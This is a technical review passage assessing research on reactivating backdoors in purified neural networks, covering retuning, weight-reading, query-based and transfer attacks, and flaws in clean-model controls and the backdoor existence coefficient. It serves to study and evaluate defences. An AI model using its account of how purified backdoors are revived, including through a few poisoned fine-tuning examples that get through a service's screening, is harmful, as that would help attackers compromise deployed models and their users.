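The comparison with Fine-Pruning is more informative than the one with CLP. CLP had never silenced either backdoor, so its high ASR after more poisoning is weak evidence about reactivation. Yang and colleagues show that a purified model's resistance to new poisoning depends on how the owner purified it, even when ASR starts near zero. They also conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but showing that would require a comparison with a model that never had a backdoor, and they compared only the three defended models and an undefended one.

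### Why not just plant a new backdoor?

The main objection to treating these results as attacks is that anyone who can change a model's weights doesn't need the old backdoor. They can train the model to respond to any trigger, using as many examples as they like. If they kept the file from before purification, they could put it back. Editing a few neurons can also be enough, as Microsoft's sleeper-agent example showed.

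An attacker might reactivate an old backdoor rather than implant a new one because reactivation may need fewer images. The fair comparison is with the number of images a never-poisoned network needs to learn the same behaviour. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, retuning used at most ten images, or 0.4% of the roughly 2,500 that the original attacker poisoned, but the original attacker may have used far more than necessary.

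For BadNets, the remnant of the backdoor seems to help such an attacker very little. Min and colleagues retuned the network with five triggered images, and they explain that ten would have significantly raised the attack success rate even on a clean network. The remnant may therefore have reduced the number of images needed by only a few, and an attacker who can retrain a classifier can presumably add the trigger patch to ten images.

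Fu and Gao's experiment shows a similarly small saving. With the same five examples, the base model went from 0% after one pass to 100% after two, so the remnant spared the attacker one training pass. In a variant where the backdoor produced phishing text in Chinese, the base model reached 25% after the first pass.

The vision-language experiment also leaves it unclear how much the remnant of a backdoor helps the attacker, because there was no clean model for comparison. Planting the original backdoors took about 300 poisoned examples, 10% of the 3,000 training examples. To reactivate them, the experimenters used between 50 and 500. Fifty is a real reduction, but 500 is more than it took to plant the backdoors.

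A better measurement would vary the number of triggered examples for both a purified and a never-poisoned model, and report how many each needs to reach, say, 90% ASR. The difference would show how much the remnant helps an attacker. None of these four papers reports this difference.

Needing less fine-tuning to reactivate a backdoor than to implant a new one could matter more to an attacker with limited control over the weights. For example, someone might slip only a handful of poisoned examples into another organisation's fine-tuning data, or a fine-tuning service might screen out most of what a malicious customer uploads. If five examples get through, and they are enough to reactivate the old backdoor but a clean model would need ten, the attack works only because of the remnant. This is plausible but untested, because the experimenters here chose both the examples and the length of training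 themselves. An attacker who only contributes data also doesn't control how many passes the owner makes over it. If the owner makes two or more, the advantage that Fu and Gao measured disappears.

So for an attacker with a free hand the objection mostly stands. Reactivation is somewhat faster than planting, but planting was already easy.

Retuning is worth doing even if no attacker ever would, because it reveals differences between defences that an ordinary ASR measurement misses. On the ResNet-18, all six defences looked safe after purification, with an average ASR between 0.7% and 3.0% for the five ordinary defences and 1.3% for exact purification. After retuning, the ASR was 84–98% for the ordinary defences and 2.2% for exact purification.

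Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the attack as a test, so the objection that few attackers have write access to the weights does not apply.

If retuning gives a purified network a high ASR but leaves a clean network's ASR low, that is good evidence that a remnant of the backdoor survived purification. A low ASR after retuning is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the result depends on the number of triggered images, the type of backdoor and, judging by the two results for BadNets after ANP, the details of the purification.

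Retuning can also contradict other tests. Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated a Backdoor Existence Coefficient, which compares a purified network's internal activity with that of the backdoored one. They rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that more of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, the two tests disagree sharply about ANP:

| Defence against BadNets | Backdoor Existence Coefficient | ASR after retuning |
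|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% |
| BTI | 0.16 | 88.6% |

ANP left more of the backdoor behind than any other defense, as measured by internal activity, but its network was by far the hardest to retune. Either at least one of these tests is a poor guide to how much of the backdoor remains, or no single quantity captures what remains. An owner should therefore be wary of calling a model clean because it passed either test.

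Retuning also may not predict what an attacker without write access could do. In the extra experiments for their query-based attack, Min and colleagues left out defences with a low ASR after retuning, because the attack is hard to carry out on them. The attack imitates a retuned network, so it has little to imitate if retuning fails to reactivate the backdoor. The experiments therefore don't show whether some other altered input would still set off the backdoor in a model that passes the retuning test.

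Retuning requires changing the purified model's weights, which Min and colleagues call "not practical in a real-world threat model". They developed the query-based attack for this reason. Their claim is too sweeping, since fine-tuning services and shared adapters give some outsiders this kind of control over a model's weights.

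## What can an attacker who cannot change the weights do?

An attacker who cannot change the purified model can still choose its inputs. In the published attacks of this kind, the attacker starts with an image that carries the original trigger, which no longer works, and makes small changes to the image, up to a fixed limit, until the model returns the attacker's label again.

Most of the evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues (2024), who compared three ways to find the alteration: reading the weights, querying the model for scores, and searching on substitute models. Each method searched for a single alteration that works on every triggered image, in effect a revised trigger. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on separate test images, so an attacker can reuse the alteration on new images without searching again.

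The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of the ResNet-18. The team planted seven different backdoors and purified each backdoored network with six defences, which makes 42 combinations. BAU, SAM, SAU and FST also appear in the retuning experiments. NC (Neural Cleanse) reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it, and NAD (neural attention distillation) is a form of fine-tuning. The table shows the average ASR over the seven backdoors:

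| Defence | Original trigger | Reading the weights | Queries with scores | Transfer from substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% | 99.16% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% | omitted |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% | 70.33% |

The table omits the transfer result for SAM because all seven of its figures in the preprint are identical to the weight-reading figures for BAU, which is almost certainly a copying error. The transfer averages below also exclude SAM.

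### Reading the weights

Reading the weights raised the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 93.9%. The rate was at least 85% in 41 of the 42 combinations. The exception was Input-Aware after BAU, at 21.8%. Input-Aware is a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image.

The average of 17% is high for purified networks because some defences had not stopped the original trigger from working. NC left the ASR of four of the seven backdoors unchanged, at 97% to 100%, presumably because it didn't detect them. NAD left three at 48% to 75%. If the original trigger still works, an attack that succeeds with an altered trigger hasn't reactivated the backdoor.

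One might expect these cases to flatter the attack, but they do the opposite to the average gain, because an ASR of 99% has almost no room to rise. In 32 of the 42 combinations, the defence had brought ASR below 10%. Averaging only those gives a clearer picture:

| Combinations | Original trigger | Reading the weights | Queries with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 17.0% | 93.9% | 59.9% |
| The 32 with a silenced backdoor | 2.3% | 92.1% | 55.5% |

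For backdoors that purification had really silenced, the average gain from reading the weights was therefore almost 90 points.

These figures hold only for the cap that the experimenters chose. When Zhu and colleagues varied the cap, they found that high success rates were hard to reach under tight caps, but that the attack came close to 100% against every defence under loose ones. An attack success rate therefore means little without a stated cap, particularly since the same method can also fool networks that were never poisoned, though less often.

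CIFAR-10 with this network also turned out to be the most favourable setting for an attacker who reads the weights. The team repeated the experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, on a traffic-sign dataset called GTSRB, and with a different architecture, VGG19. These are averages over all backdoors and defences:

| Network and dataset | Reading the weights | Queries with scores |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 59.93% |
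| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 85.15% | 51.04% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 71.04% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 67.14% | 61.81% |

An attacker who read the weights beat one who saw only scores by about five points on the traffic signs and by 34 points on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights private seems to help an owner much more on some tasks than on others.

### Queries that return scores

An attacker who sees only scores can try many small changes and keep those that raise the probability of the target label. With up to 10,000 queries per image, this raised the attack success rate by 42.95 percentage points on average.

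Outcomes varied widely around the average. Among the 32 silenced backdoors, ASR after the query attack ranged from 1.2% to 89.3%, and it stayed below 50% in 13 of them. In six of the 42 combinations, the altered trigger worked less well than the original. In the two most striking cases, NAD had only weakened the backdoor, and altering the trigger lowered ASR from 47.64% to 14.14% for Blended and from 75.47% to 17.01% for LF, which uses a smooth, nearly invisible pattern.

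In those cases, an attacker would have done better to leave the image alone. The search starts from an arbitrary alteration, which can damage a trigger that still partly works, and it probably stopped before making up for that damage.

A low ASR under the query attack is poor evidence that a network is safe. For the LF backdoor after FST, for example, the original trigger had an ASR of 5.4%. The query attack lowered this to 1.2%, while an attacker who read the weights reached 98.2% under the same cap. An alteration that works on nearly every image therefore existed, but the query search failed to find it. A better search might succeed, and Zhu and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to narrow the gap between the two attacks.

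They also suggest why the query attack did relatively badly against FST. This defence resets the network's final layer, which they think may cut the connection between the backdoor's internal activity and the target label. But an attacker who read the weights still reached 96.5% on average against FST, and that attacker should have struggled too if the reset had cut the connection. A more cautious interpretation is that FST makes the right alteration harder to find without access to the weights. That helps only if the owner can keep the purified model's weights secret.

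The query attack failed on more than half of the test images in 13 of the 32 relevant cases, despite a large query budget. Zhu and colleagues' statement in the conference abstract that dormant backdoors "can be easily re-activated" is therefore too strong for this attack, though it fairly describes what an attacker who reads the weights achieved on CIFAR-10.

### Substitute models

For the transfer experiments, Zhu and colleagues split their six defences into two groups of three. They looked for an alteration that worked on all the networks in one group, then tested it on the networks in the other.

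This worked surprisingly well for an attacker who never sees the target. Across the 26 silenced backdoors that remain after leaving out SAM, the average ASR was 82.6%. The individual results fall into two clumps. Of all 35 combinations, 31 reached at least 76%, while the other four stayed below 25%:

| Defence and backdoor | Transfer ASR | ASR when reading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FST, Blended | 24.07% | 99.62% |
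| FST, Trojan | 21.79% | 97.28% |
| BAU, SSBA | 20.44% | 91.29% |
| SAU, Input-Aware | 15.56% | 85.39% |

In all four cases the target was vulnerable to some alteration, but not to the one prepared on the substitutes. An attacker with no access to the target could not have known this beforehand.

In the first table's averages, the transfer attack did better against NC, NAD and BAU than the attack that used the target's own weights. The gap is clearest for the Input-Aware backdoor after BAU, where the transfer attack reached 99.8% and the attack that used the weights reached only 21.8%. But an attacker who can read the weights can also use the transfer attack, so having access to them cannot leave the attacker worse off.

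The explanation must lie in the conditions, because the transfer attacker had more triggered images and a different kind of cap. At least for this backdoor, an attacker can recover more than the weight-reading result, which Zhu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. A network may therefore look resistant under one cap and still be almost completely vulnerable under another.

The experiments also give the attacker more access than "no access" suggests, because the substitutes and the targets were purified versions of the same backdoored networks. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who supplied the compromised model and kept a copy. An attacker who only poisoned a dataset would have to train their own network, with different weights, and prepare the alteration on that. The main experiments don't cover this case. Such an attacker may well have some success, since alterations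 often carry over between separately trained networks in ordinary misclassification attacks, but the 82.6% figure is not an estimate of their success rate.

### The same attacks on CLIP

Zhu and colleagues also attacked CLIP. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 image-caption pairs, including 1,500 they had poisoned so that triggered images would match the word "banana". They then purified it with either ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs or CleanCLIP, and tested it on sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The attacker didn't know about this final task when preparing the alteration.

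| Defence and backdoor | Original trigger | Reading the weights | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, BadNets | 64.60% | 82.05% | 82.73% |
| Fine-tuning, Blended | 49.77% | 96.57% | 98.64% |
| Fine-tuning, SIG | 30.91% | 92.56% | 87.99% |
| Fine-tuning, TrojanVQA | 82.07% | 97.14% | 97.46% |
| CleanCLIP, BadNets | 17.29% | 57.76% | 47.30% |
| CleanCLIP, Blended | 18.57% | 89.61% | 72.65% |
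| CleanCLIP, SIG | 21.68% | 87.04% | 82.55% |
| CleanCLIP, TrojanVQA | 49.82% | 87.43% | 78.25% |

The paper's text gives average gains of 34.87 points after fine-tuning and 43.35 after CleanCLIP, but doesn't specify which attack produced them. These figures match the transfer attack's results. An attack that reads the weights raised ASR by 35.24 points after fine-tuning and 53.62 after CleanCLIP.

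Neither defence had fully disabled any of these backdoors. Even where a defence worked best, the original trigger still worked on one image in six. The experiment shows that an attacker can greatly strengthen a weakened backdoor in a larger model, which is a problem for anyone relying on these two defences. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can reactivate a backdoor in CLIP after a defence has brought its ASR close to zero.

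The strong transfer results also call for some caution, because the experiment included only two defences and CleanCLIP is itself a kind of fine-tuning on clean pairs. The team suggests this similarity is one reason transfer did almost as well as reading the weights. A model protected by an unrelated defence might be harder to attack. The experiments included no query attack on CLIP, so they don't show what an attacker could do with scores alone.

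### Does the Query-based Reactivation Attack need only queries?

Min and colleagues report a larger gain than the query attack above achieved. Their Query-based Reactivation Attack raised ASR by an average of 66.13 points across five defences and four backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The purified networks started at about 1.9%, so the attack must have reached roughly 68%. Retuning the same networks had produced an ASR of 91%.

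Unlike the attack of Zhu and colleagues (2024), this method produces a separate alteration for each image to imitate the effect of retuning. If it really needed only queries, it would be the strongest published evidence that an ordinary user of a purified model can bring a backdoor back.

The query-only label has some merit. The attacker submits altered images to a model the owner controls, as any user would, and never modifies the model. The quantity the attacker minimises is also defined entirely in terms of outputs and does not explicitly refer to any model's weights. Min and colleagues accordingly describe the attack as working "solely through model querying", and Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept this description.

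The difficulty is whose outputs the attacker needs. The published objective involves three networks:

| Network whose outputs the attacker uses | What it takes to get them |
|---|---|
| The purified target | Queries that return full scores |
| A retuned copy of the purified target | The target's weights and a few triggered images |
| An exactly purified network | A copy of the backdoored network, triggered images and their correct labels |

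The owner's service provides only the outputs in the top row. The exactly purified network is a smaller obstacle than the retuned copy, because whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and may have kept the backdoored file. Sending the target more inputs doesn't help with the retuned copy.

Results from Zhu and colleagues (2026) support the view that the query-based attack depends on retuning. They followed the original implementation and applied both retuning and the query-based attack to ten backdoors after each of four existing defences. The query-based attack had a lower ASR than retuning in 37 of these 40 cases and a higher one in only two. Where retuning failed, the query-based attack usually failed as well. For example, it reached only 2.4% for BadNets after ANP, a case that had resisted retuning. There is no obvious reason why the results of an attack that relied only on queries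 would follow those of retuning so closely.

It therefore makes more sense to count this as a weight-reading attack. As such, the 66-point gain is a sound and worrying result, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with only a limited number of queries. The same applies to the average ASR of 45% to 56% that Zhu and colleagues (2026) report against the four existing defences, because they use the same method.

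An outsider's success rate would probably be closer to the 32.1% that Min and colleagues averaged against defences they had not prepared for. That is less than half the attack's rate on the networks it was prepared for, but the attack doesn't need the target's weights. Preparing it requires a purified network, which an attacker who kept the backdoored model can make.

The 32.1% figure is only a rough guide. It could be too low, because the team describes the test as an initial investigation and plans to make the attack transfer better. It could also be too high for many attackers, because the purified networks in the experiment came from the same backdoored networks, as they also did in the transfer tests of Zhu and colleagues (2024).

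The 2024 transfer attack did much better, with an average success rate of 82.6% on silenced backdoors. Any explanation is partly guesswork, because the two experiments differ in the defences, the backdoors, the caps and the number of substitutes. One difference that seems especially relevant is that Min and colleagues penalise alterations that also fool the exactly purified network, to exclude tricks that would work on any classifier. Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply no such penalty, so some of their higher success rate may come from ordinary misclassification that has little to do with the backdoor.

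### A second test with full scores

If the Query-based Reactivation Attack belongs with the weight-reading attacks, there is less evidence about attackers who only send queries. That evidence includes the experiments of Zhu and colleagues (2024) and an evaluation by another team in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025). The latter paper proposes a pruning defence called IMS, which learns a mask and its inverse together. Applying the mask should remove the backdoor and keep the network's ordinary abilities, while applying the inverse should keep the backdoor and remove those abilities. Learning both is meant to identify the parts of the network responsible for the backdoor more reliably than pruning in one direction.

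In an appendix, they test IMS, SAM and SAU against the attack of Zhu and colleagues (2024) on the traffic-sign dataset. The attacker may send unlimited queries and receives the probability of every label. The tests cover five backdoors in two architectures, a ResNet and the smaller MobileNet. The table shows ASR after the attack:

| Backdoor and network | IMS | SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, ResNet | 61.39% | 58.45% | 0.41% |
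| BadNets, MobileNet | 78.18% | 58.01% | 44.07% |
| BPP, ResNet | 19.06% | 43.75% | 41.64% |
| BPP, MobileNet | 28.34% | 44.14% | 26.53% |
| Input-Aware, ResNet | 44.15% | 73.90% | 22.81% |
| Input-Aware, MobileNet | 37.86% | 51.04% | 22.90% |
| SSBA, ResNet | 98.19% | 84.34% | 70.68% |
| SSBA, MobileNet | 94.42% | 94.47% | 67.27% |
| WaNet, ResNet | 91.59% | 49.86% | 63.94% |
| WaNet, MobileNet | 51.03% | 52.83% | 43.16% |
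| Average | 60.4% | 61.1% | 40.3% |

The averages are similar to the 2024 results, and SAU again does better than SAM. A separate team found this on a different dataset, so it is less likely that the query attack works only for its inventors. In most cases, ASR stayed well below 100% even without a limit on queries. The two experiments differ too much to isolate the effect of the limit, but the result suggests that more queries alone may not make up for not having the weights.

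The results in this table vary as much as before. SAU almost completely stopped the attack on BadNets in the ResNet but let it succeed on 44% of images in the MobileNet. In the ResNet, IMS had the lowest ASR of the three for BPP and by far the highest for WaNet, so an owner who tested IMS on a single backdoor could conclude that it works well or badly depending on which backdoor they chose.

Dunnett and colleagues write that ASR for IMS stayed below 50% in half of the scenarios, but their table has only four such cases out of ten, and the fifth-lowest is 51.03%. They describe the alterations as specific to each image, whereas the 2024 paper describes one alteration shared by all images. If they did tailor the alterations, their attacker had an easier task, because each alteration had to work on only one image. The table doesn't give the ASR of the original trigger in these ten networks. Across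 all the paper's main experiments, the median ASR for these three defences was between 2.3% and 4.2% when defenders had the same amount of clean data, so most of the backdoors were probably silent, though a few may not have been.

A second measurement in the appendix qualifies SAU's good result. ASR counts only the images that receive the attacker's chosen label. The recovery difference ratio (RDR) measures how far the network falls short of giving triggered images their correct labels:

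RDR = 1 − *η*/*α*

Here *η* is the share of triggered images that the defended network labels correctly, and *α* is the network's clean accuracy before the defence. An RDR of zero means the trigger does not affect accuracy. Under the query attack, the average RDR was 69.0% for IMS, 64.7% for SAM and 66.8% for SAU.

By this measure the three defences are nearly equal. SAU kept many altered images from getting the attacker's label, but the network still mislabelled about as many altered images as it did under the other defences. SAU is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs a stop sign to pass as one particular other sign, but makes little difference to one who just wants the sign misread. Only errors that produce the attacker's label resemble the original backdoor, so ASR is the right measure of reactivation. But an owner who looks only at ASR would underestimate how often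 the altered images still cause errors.

### Labels, text and language models

All of these attacks assume that the attacker has detailed scores or access to somebody's weights. Zhu and colleagues (2024) and Dunnett and colleagues give the attacker the predicted probabilities. Min and colleagues use the raw scores from which a network calculates its probabilities, as do Zhu and colleagues (2026). None of the four papers reports a test in which the attacker sees only the final label.

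The score-based results are a poor guide to what an attacker who sees only labels could do, because the query search relies on small score improvements that labels don't reveal. Label-only methods exist for ordinary misclassification, but these papers don't apply one to a purified backdoor.

The transfer results set a minimum for what an attacker who sees only labels can achieve, because that attacker can do anything that an attacker with no access can. Hiding the scores would therefore not have prevented any of the successes in the transfer experiments. A label-only service is no safer than those results indicate against an attacker who kept the backdoored model and knows the trigger. How safe it is against an attacker who has no suitable substitute models is an open question.

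There is even less evidence for language models. The four papers contain no attempt to reactivate a backdoor in a text-generating model by altering its prompt, whether the attacker can read the weights, see token probabilities or see only the text. The closest case is CLIP, which processes text, but the attacker alters the image and the model outputs matching scores. Min and colleagues name language models and image generators as subjects for later work. Fu and Gao's adapter experiments did reactivate a backdoor in a language model, but by training the model further on poisoned examples.

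The image results also may not carry over directly to prompts. An attacker can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a tiny amount, and these changes can add up to a large effect without anyone seeing them. The smallest possible change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token. An attacker who reads the weights can still calculate which token changes look promising, but has to choose among them instead of adjusting the prompt gradually. What counts as a small change is also less clear for a prompt. Changing one word of a four-word trigger phrase may leave the prompt looking just as innocent, or turn the phrase into a different trigger.

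This could make silenced backdoors harder to reactivate through the input in language models than in image classifiers. It could also be a minor obstacle, because prompts are long and users can write almost anything in them without arousing suspicion. We can't tell which from the image experiments.

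## Do these attacks wake the old backdoor or create a new weakness?

An attack on a purified model can reach a high attack success rate (ASR) without reactivating the old backdoor. A few poisoned examples can teach the same behaviour to a model that never had a backdoor. A slightly altered picture, called an adversarial example, can also make a classifier that was never poisoned return the attacker's label.

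A driver whose car misreads a stop sign won't care which of these happened, but the model's owner should. If a purified model is no easier to attack than a clean one, purification has done its job, and the owner should work on protecting the weights or on making the model harder to fool in general. If it is easier to attack, part of the backdoor probably survived. The useful figure is therefore a difference:

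effect of the remnant = ASR of the purified model under attack − ASR of a clean model under the same attack

### Retuning a clean classifier

For retuning, the difference is large. Min and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images the same brief fine-tuning as the purified networks. The last column shows the lowest ASR that retuning produced under any of the five ordinary defences:

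| Backdoor | Triggered images used | Clean network before | Clean network after | Purified networks after, lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.57% | 0.20% | 100% |
| Blended | 1 | 0.90% | 8.12% | 54.93% |
| SSBA | 10 | 0.61% | 1.26% | 68.57% |
| LC | 2 | 0.81% | 1.33% | 90.36% |

Even the smallest gap, for Blended, is 47 points. On the larger networks and the other two datasets, clean networks stayed between 0.25% and 4.64%. Gaps of this size are hard to explain without a remnant of the backdoor.

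In the Blended row, one triggered image among 1,000 raised the clean network's ASR from 0.90% to 8.12%. The clean network had no backdoor to reactivate, so some of the rise in the purified networks may also come from learning a new one.

A few purified networks did no worse than clean ones. In the 1% poisoning case where retuning failed after ANP, the clean network had a higher ASR for Blended (2.77%) than the purified one. That case provides no evidence of a remnant of the old backdoor, regardless of the average over all cases.

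This control is incomplete because the clean network was never purified. Purification prunes neurons or resets layers, which could conceivably make any network learn a new trigger faster. Purifying a clean network, retuning it, and checking whether its ASR stays low would test this directly, but Min and colleagues don't report such a test.

The exact purification experiment partly fills this gap, because its network had gone through 20 passes of purification. After retuning, that network's average attack success rate was 2.2%, against 2.7% for the clean network. So fine-tuning a backdoored network doesn't in itself make it easy to retune.

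An exactly purified network is an imperfect stand-in for a clean one, though, because it has been trained to ignore this particular trigger and a clean network has not. For Blended, the exactly purified network ended at 4.93%, below the clean network's 8.12%. Exact purification is better understood as showing what a defender with perfect information can achieve.

Refool was not the only exception in the repeat by Zhu and colleagues (2026). Retuning also raised the attack success rate of exactly purified networks to 26.1% for SSBA on CIFAR-10 and to 42.3% for Blended on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper states that clean models resist retuning, but its results tables use exact purification as the reference and include no clean network. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether retuning reactivated the old backdoor or planted a new one in these cases.

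### Which clean language model?

In Fu and Gao's language-model test, the untouched base model was only one training pass behind the purified one, so an experimenter could easily miss the difference between waking an old backdoor and creating a new weakness. Anyone who measured only after the second pass would have found a strong apparent reactivation in the purified model, even though the base model produced exactly the same result.

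Fu and Gao also controlled for the possibility that merging one adapter and attaching another gives the training some advantage. They set one of the poisoned adapter's two matrices to zero, so that the adapter contributed nothing, and ran the test again. As with the base model, the ASR was 0% and then 100%, and the first-pass training loss was 2.266, compared with the base model's 2.270.

The base model may not be the fairest comparison, because the poisoned adapter had also learned from about 1,000 harmless examples. An adapter trained only on 1,000 harmless examples reached 0% after the first pass and 41.7% after the second. Compared with this control, the purified model differs from a clean one even after the second pass, by 58 points. But ordinary training seems to have made the control harder to poison than the base model, and part of the difference may exist because purification removed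 that protection from the poisoned adapter. The first pass is easier to interpret because both clean controls stayed at 0%.

Measuring after the first pass does not always distinguish a reactivated backdoor from a new weakness. The base model had already begun to learn the Chinese phishing variant by then, so other models or payloads might need to be measured earlier.

### Fooling a clean classifier

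The controls are much less favourable to the claim of reactivation when the attacker changes the input. Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran their weight-reading and query attacks on clean networks as well as purified ones:

| Network and dataset | Reading weights, clean | Reading weights, purified | Queries, clean | Queries, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
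| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

The purified networks were easier to fool than the clean ones in every row, and the team concludes that they are "indeed more fragile". But the attack success rate on clean networks was, on average, more than three-quarters of the rate on purified ones, so most of what these attacks achieve doesn't require a backdoor.

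The main CIFAR-10 experiment gives even weaker evidence of reactivation once we leave out the backdoors that purification failed to silence. The query attack averaged 55.5% ASR on the 32 silenced backdoors and 57.0% on clean networks. The two averages don't weight the seven backdoors equally, so the small difference means little, but this experiment gives no sign that the query attack usually reactivated anything. An attacker who read the weights reached 92.1% on the silenced backdoors, almost 90 points above the original trigger. That was only about seven points higher than the 85.0% the same attacker reached on clean networks.

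Tiny-ImageNet provides the best evidence for a remnant, with gaps of 31 and 27 points. One reason may be that it has 200 labels, while GTSRB has 43 and CIFAR-10 has 10. For the PreAct-ResNet18, the weight-reading attack was less successful on clean networks when the dataset had more labels. If an attacker can make nearly any network output the target label, a remnant can add little to the success rate. A tighter cap on the alteration would presumably separate purified networks from clean ones better on CIFAR-10.

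As with retuning, the clean networks had not been purified, and here that could bias the comparison in either direction. Some defences, such as SAU and BAU, train the network on deliberately altered images, which tends to make any network harder to fool. If that happened here, the table understates the effect of the backdoor's remnant, because without it the purified networks would have been less vulnerable than the clean ones. Other defences may have made their networks more fragile for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, in which case the table overstates the remnant's effect.

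The comparison also leaves out the transfer attack, where a clean control would be especially informative. An alteration prepared on purified substitutes would be an ordinary adversarial example if it also fooled a clean network. If it worked only on networks derived from the same backdoored one, that would suggest it relied on something they retained from that network. The high transfer rates on purified networks fit either explanation.

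### Penalising alterations that fool a clean model

Min and colleagues ran into this problem while developing their Query-based Reactivation Attack. The first version, which only imitated the effect of retuning, also fooled the clean model. They suspected that it was finding something like adversarial examples, so they added the penalty for alterations that fool the exactly purified model, their stand-in for a clean one.

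As intended, the resulting alterations raised the attack success rate on purified networks but not on clean ones, and they had little effect on images without the original trigger. The paper concludes that the alteration accurately captures the changes needed to reactivate the backdoor and is "not a typical adversarial perturbation".

The experiment shows that some alterations, combined with the trigger, affect purified networks but not clean ones. The two kinds of network therefore still respond differently to triggered pictures. This difference is better evidence of a remnant of the backdoor than a high ASR alone.

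The low attack success rate (ASR) on clean models does not prove that the alteration wakes the original backdoor. The team trained the attack with a penalty for succeeding on a clean-like model, and chose the penalty's strength to get a high ASR on purified models and a low one on clean models. The low ASR on clean models is therefore partly a result of the design, not an independent check. Adversarial examples made for one network often fail on another anyway, and the penalty removes those that transfer, which may leave ones that work only on the purified network.

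The result for pictures without the trigger has a similar weakness. The attack uses a small network to generate an alteration from each picture. This network could learn to detect the trigger and produce a harmful alteration only when the trigger is present. A stricter test would take the alteration made for a triggered picture and add it to the same picture without the trigger. If the purified classifier still returned the attacker's label, the trigger would be unnecessary and the alteration would be an ordinary adversarial example.

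### Comparing activity inside the networks

Because outputs are ambiguous, researchers have also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed the backdoor existence coefficient, which uses the backdoored network, the purified network and a clean one, all given the same triggered pictures.

The calculation starts by finding the neurons whose activity in the backdoored network changes most when the trigger is present. For each layer, it then measures how similar two networks are on those neurons, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let *X* and *Y* be tables of the two networks' activity, with one row per picture and the average of each column subtracted. In its common linear form,

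CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if one table is just a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and near 0 if the two networks group the pictures in unrelated ways.

Call the purified network P, the backdoored one B and the clean one C, and let *S* be the CKA similarity in one layer. The coefficient for that layer is

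*c* = [*S*(P, B) − *S*(C, B)] / [*S*(B, B) − *S*(C, B)]

and the coefficient for the whole network is the average over layers. Take some invented values. If the purified network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.8, the backdoored network's similarity to itself is 1, and the clean network's similarity to it is 0.3, then *c* = (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71. The purified network has kept 71% of the extra similarity that separates the backdoored network from the clean one.

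The 2024 paper gives the coefficient's range as 0 to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the purified network's similarity in the example were 0.2, *c* would be −0.14. Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that values sometimes fall below zero, and convert the network's average coefficient, *ρ*, to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*ρ* − 0.5)))

This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but changes what the numbers mean. The score is now 0.12 for a network exactly as similar to the backdoored network as the clean one is, and 0.88 for the backdoored network itself. Converting the published scores back shows that 11 of the 49 come from negative coefficients, the lowest about −0.56. A purified network can't have less of the backdoor than a clean network, which has none, so the coefficient must also reflect other differences between networks.

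Early layers are one likely source of trouble because they detect simple features such as edges. Even unrelated networks can be very similar in these layers, which makes the coefficient's denominator tiny, so small differences in similarity change the coefficient a lot. For example, with a hypothetical clean similarity of 0.95, purified similarities of 0.97 and 0.93 give coefficients of 0.4 and −0.4. Zhu and colleagues (2026) used only the last ten convolutional layers of their ResNet-18 because they considered early layers more general and more susceptible to noise.

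A more basic problem is that the purified network began as the backdoored one, while the clean network was trained separately. We should therefore expect the purified network to resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean network does, even in ways unrelated to the trigger. Selecting trigger-sensitive neurons reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the same neurons also help to classify ordinary pictures. Calculating the coefficient for exact purification, which starts from the same backdoored network, would be a useful check, but the 2026 table of scores doesn't include it.

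The scores are also poor indicators of how often a backdoor works. After BAU, the Narcissus backdoor still worked on 99.7% of triggered images, and the network scored 0.60. After ANP, BadNets worked on under 1%, and the network scored 0.62. These are different backdoors, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a network with a fully working backdoor should score close to 0.88.

Nor is BadNets after ANP the only case in which a high score went with a low ASR after retuning. Among BTI, ANP and SAU, ANP had the highest score for all seven backdoors in the table and the lowest ASR after retuning for four of them. (BTI's scores for BadNets and Blended are identical to four decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error, but either way they are far below ANP's.)

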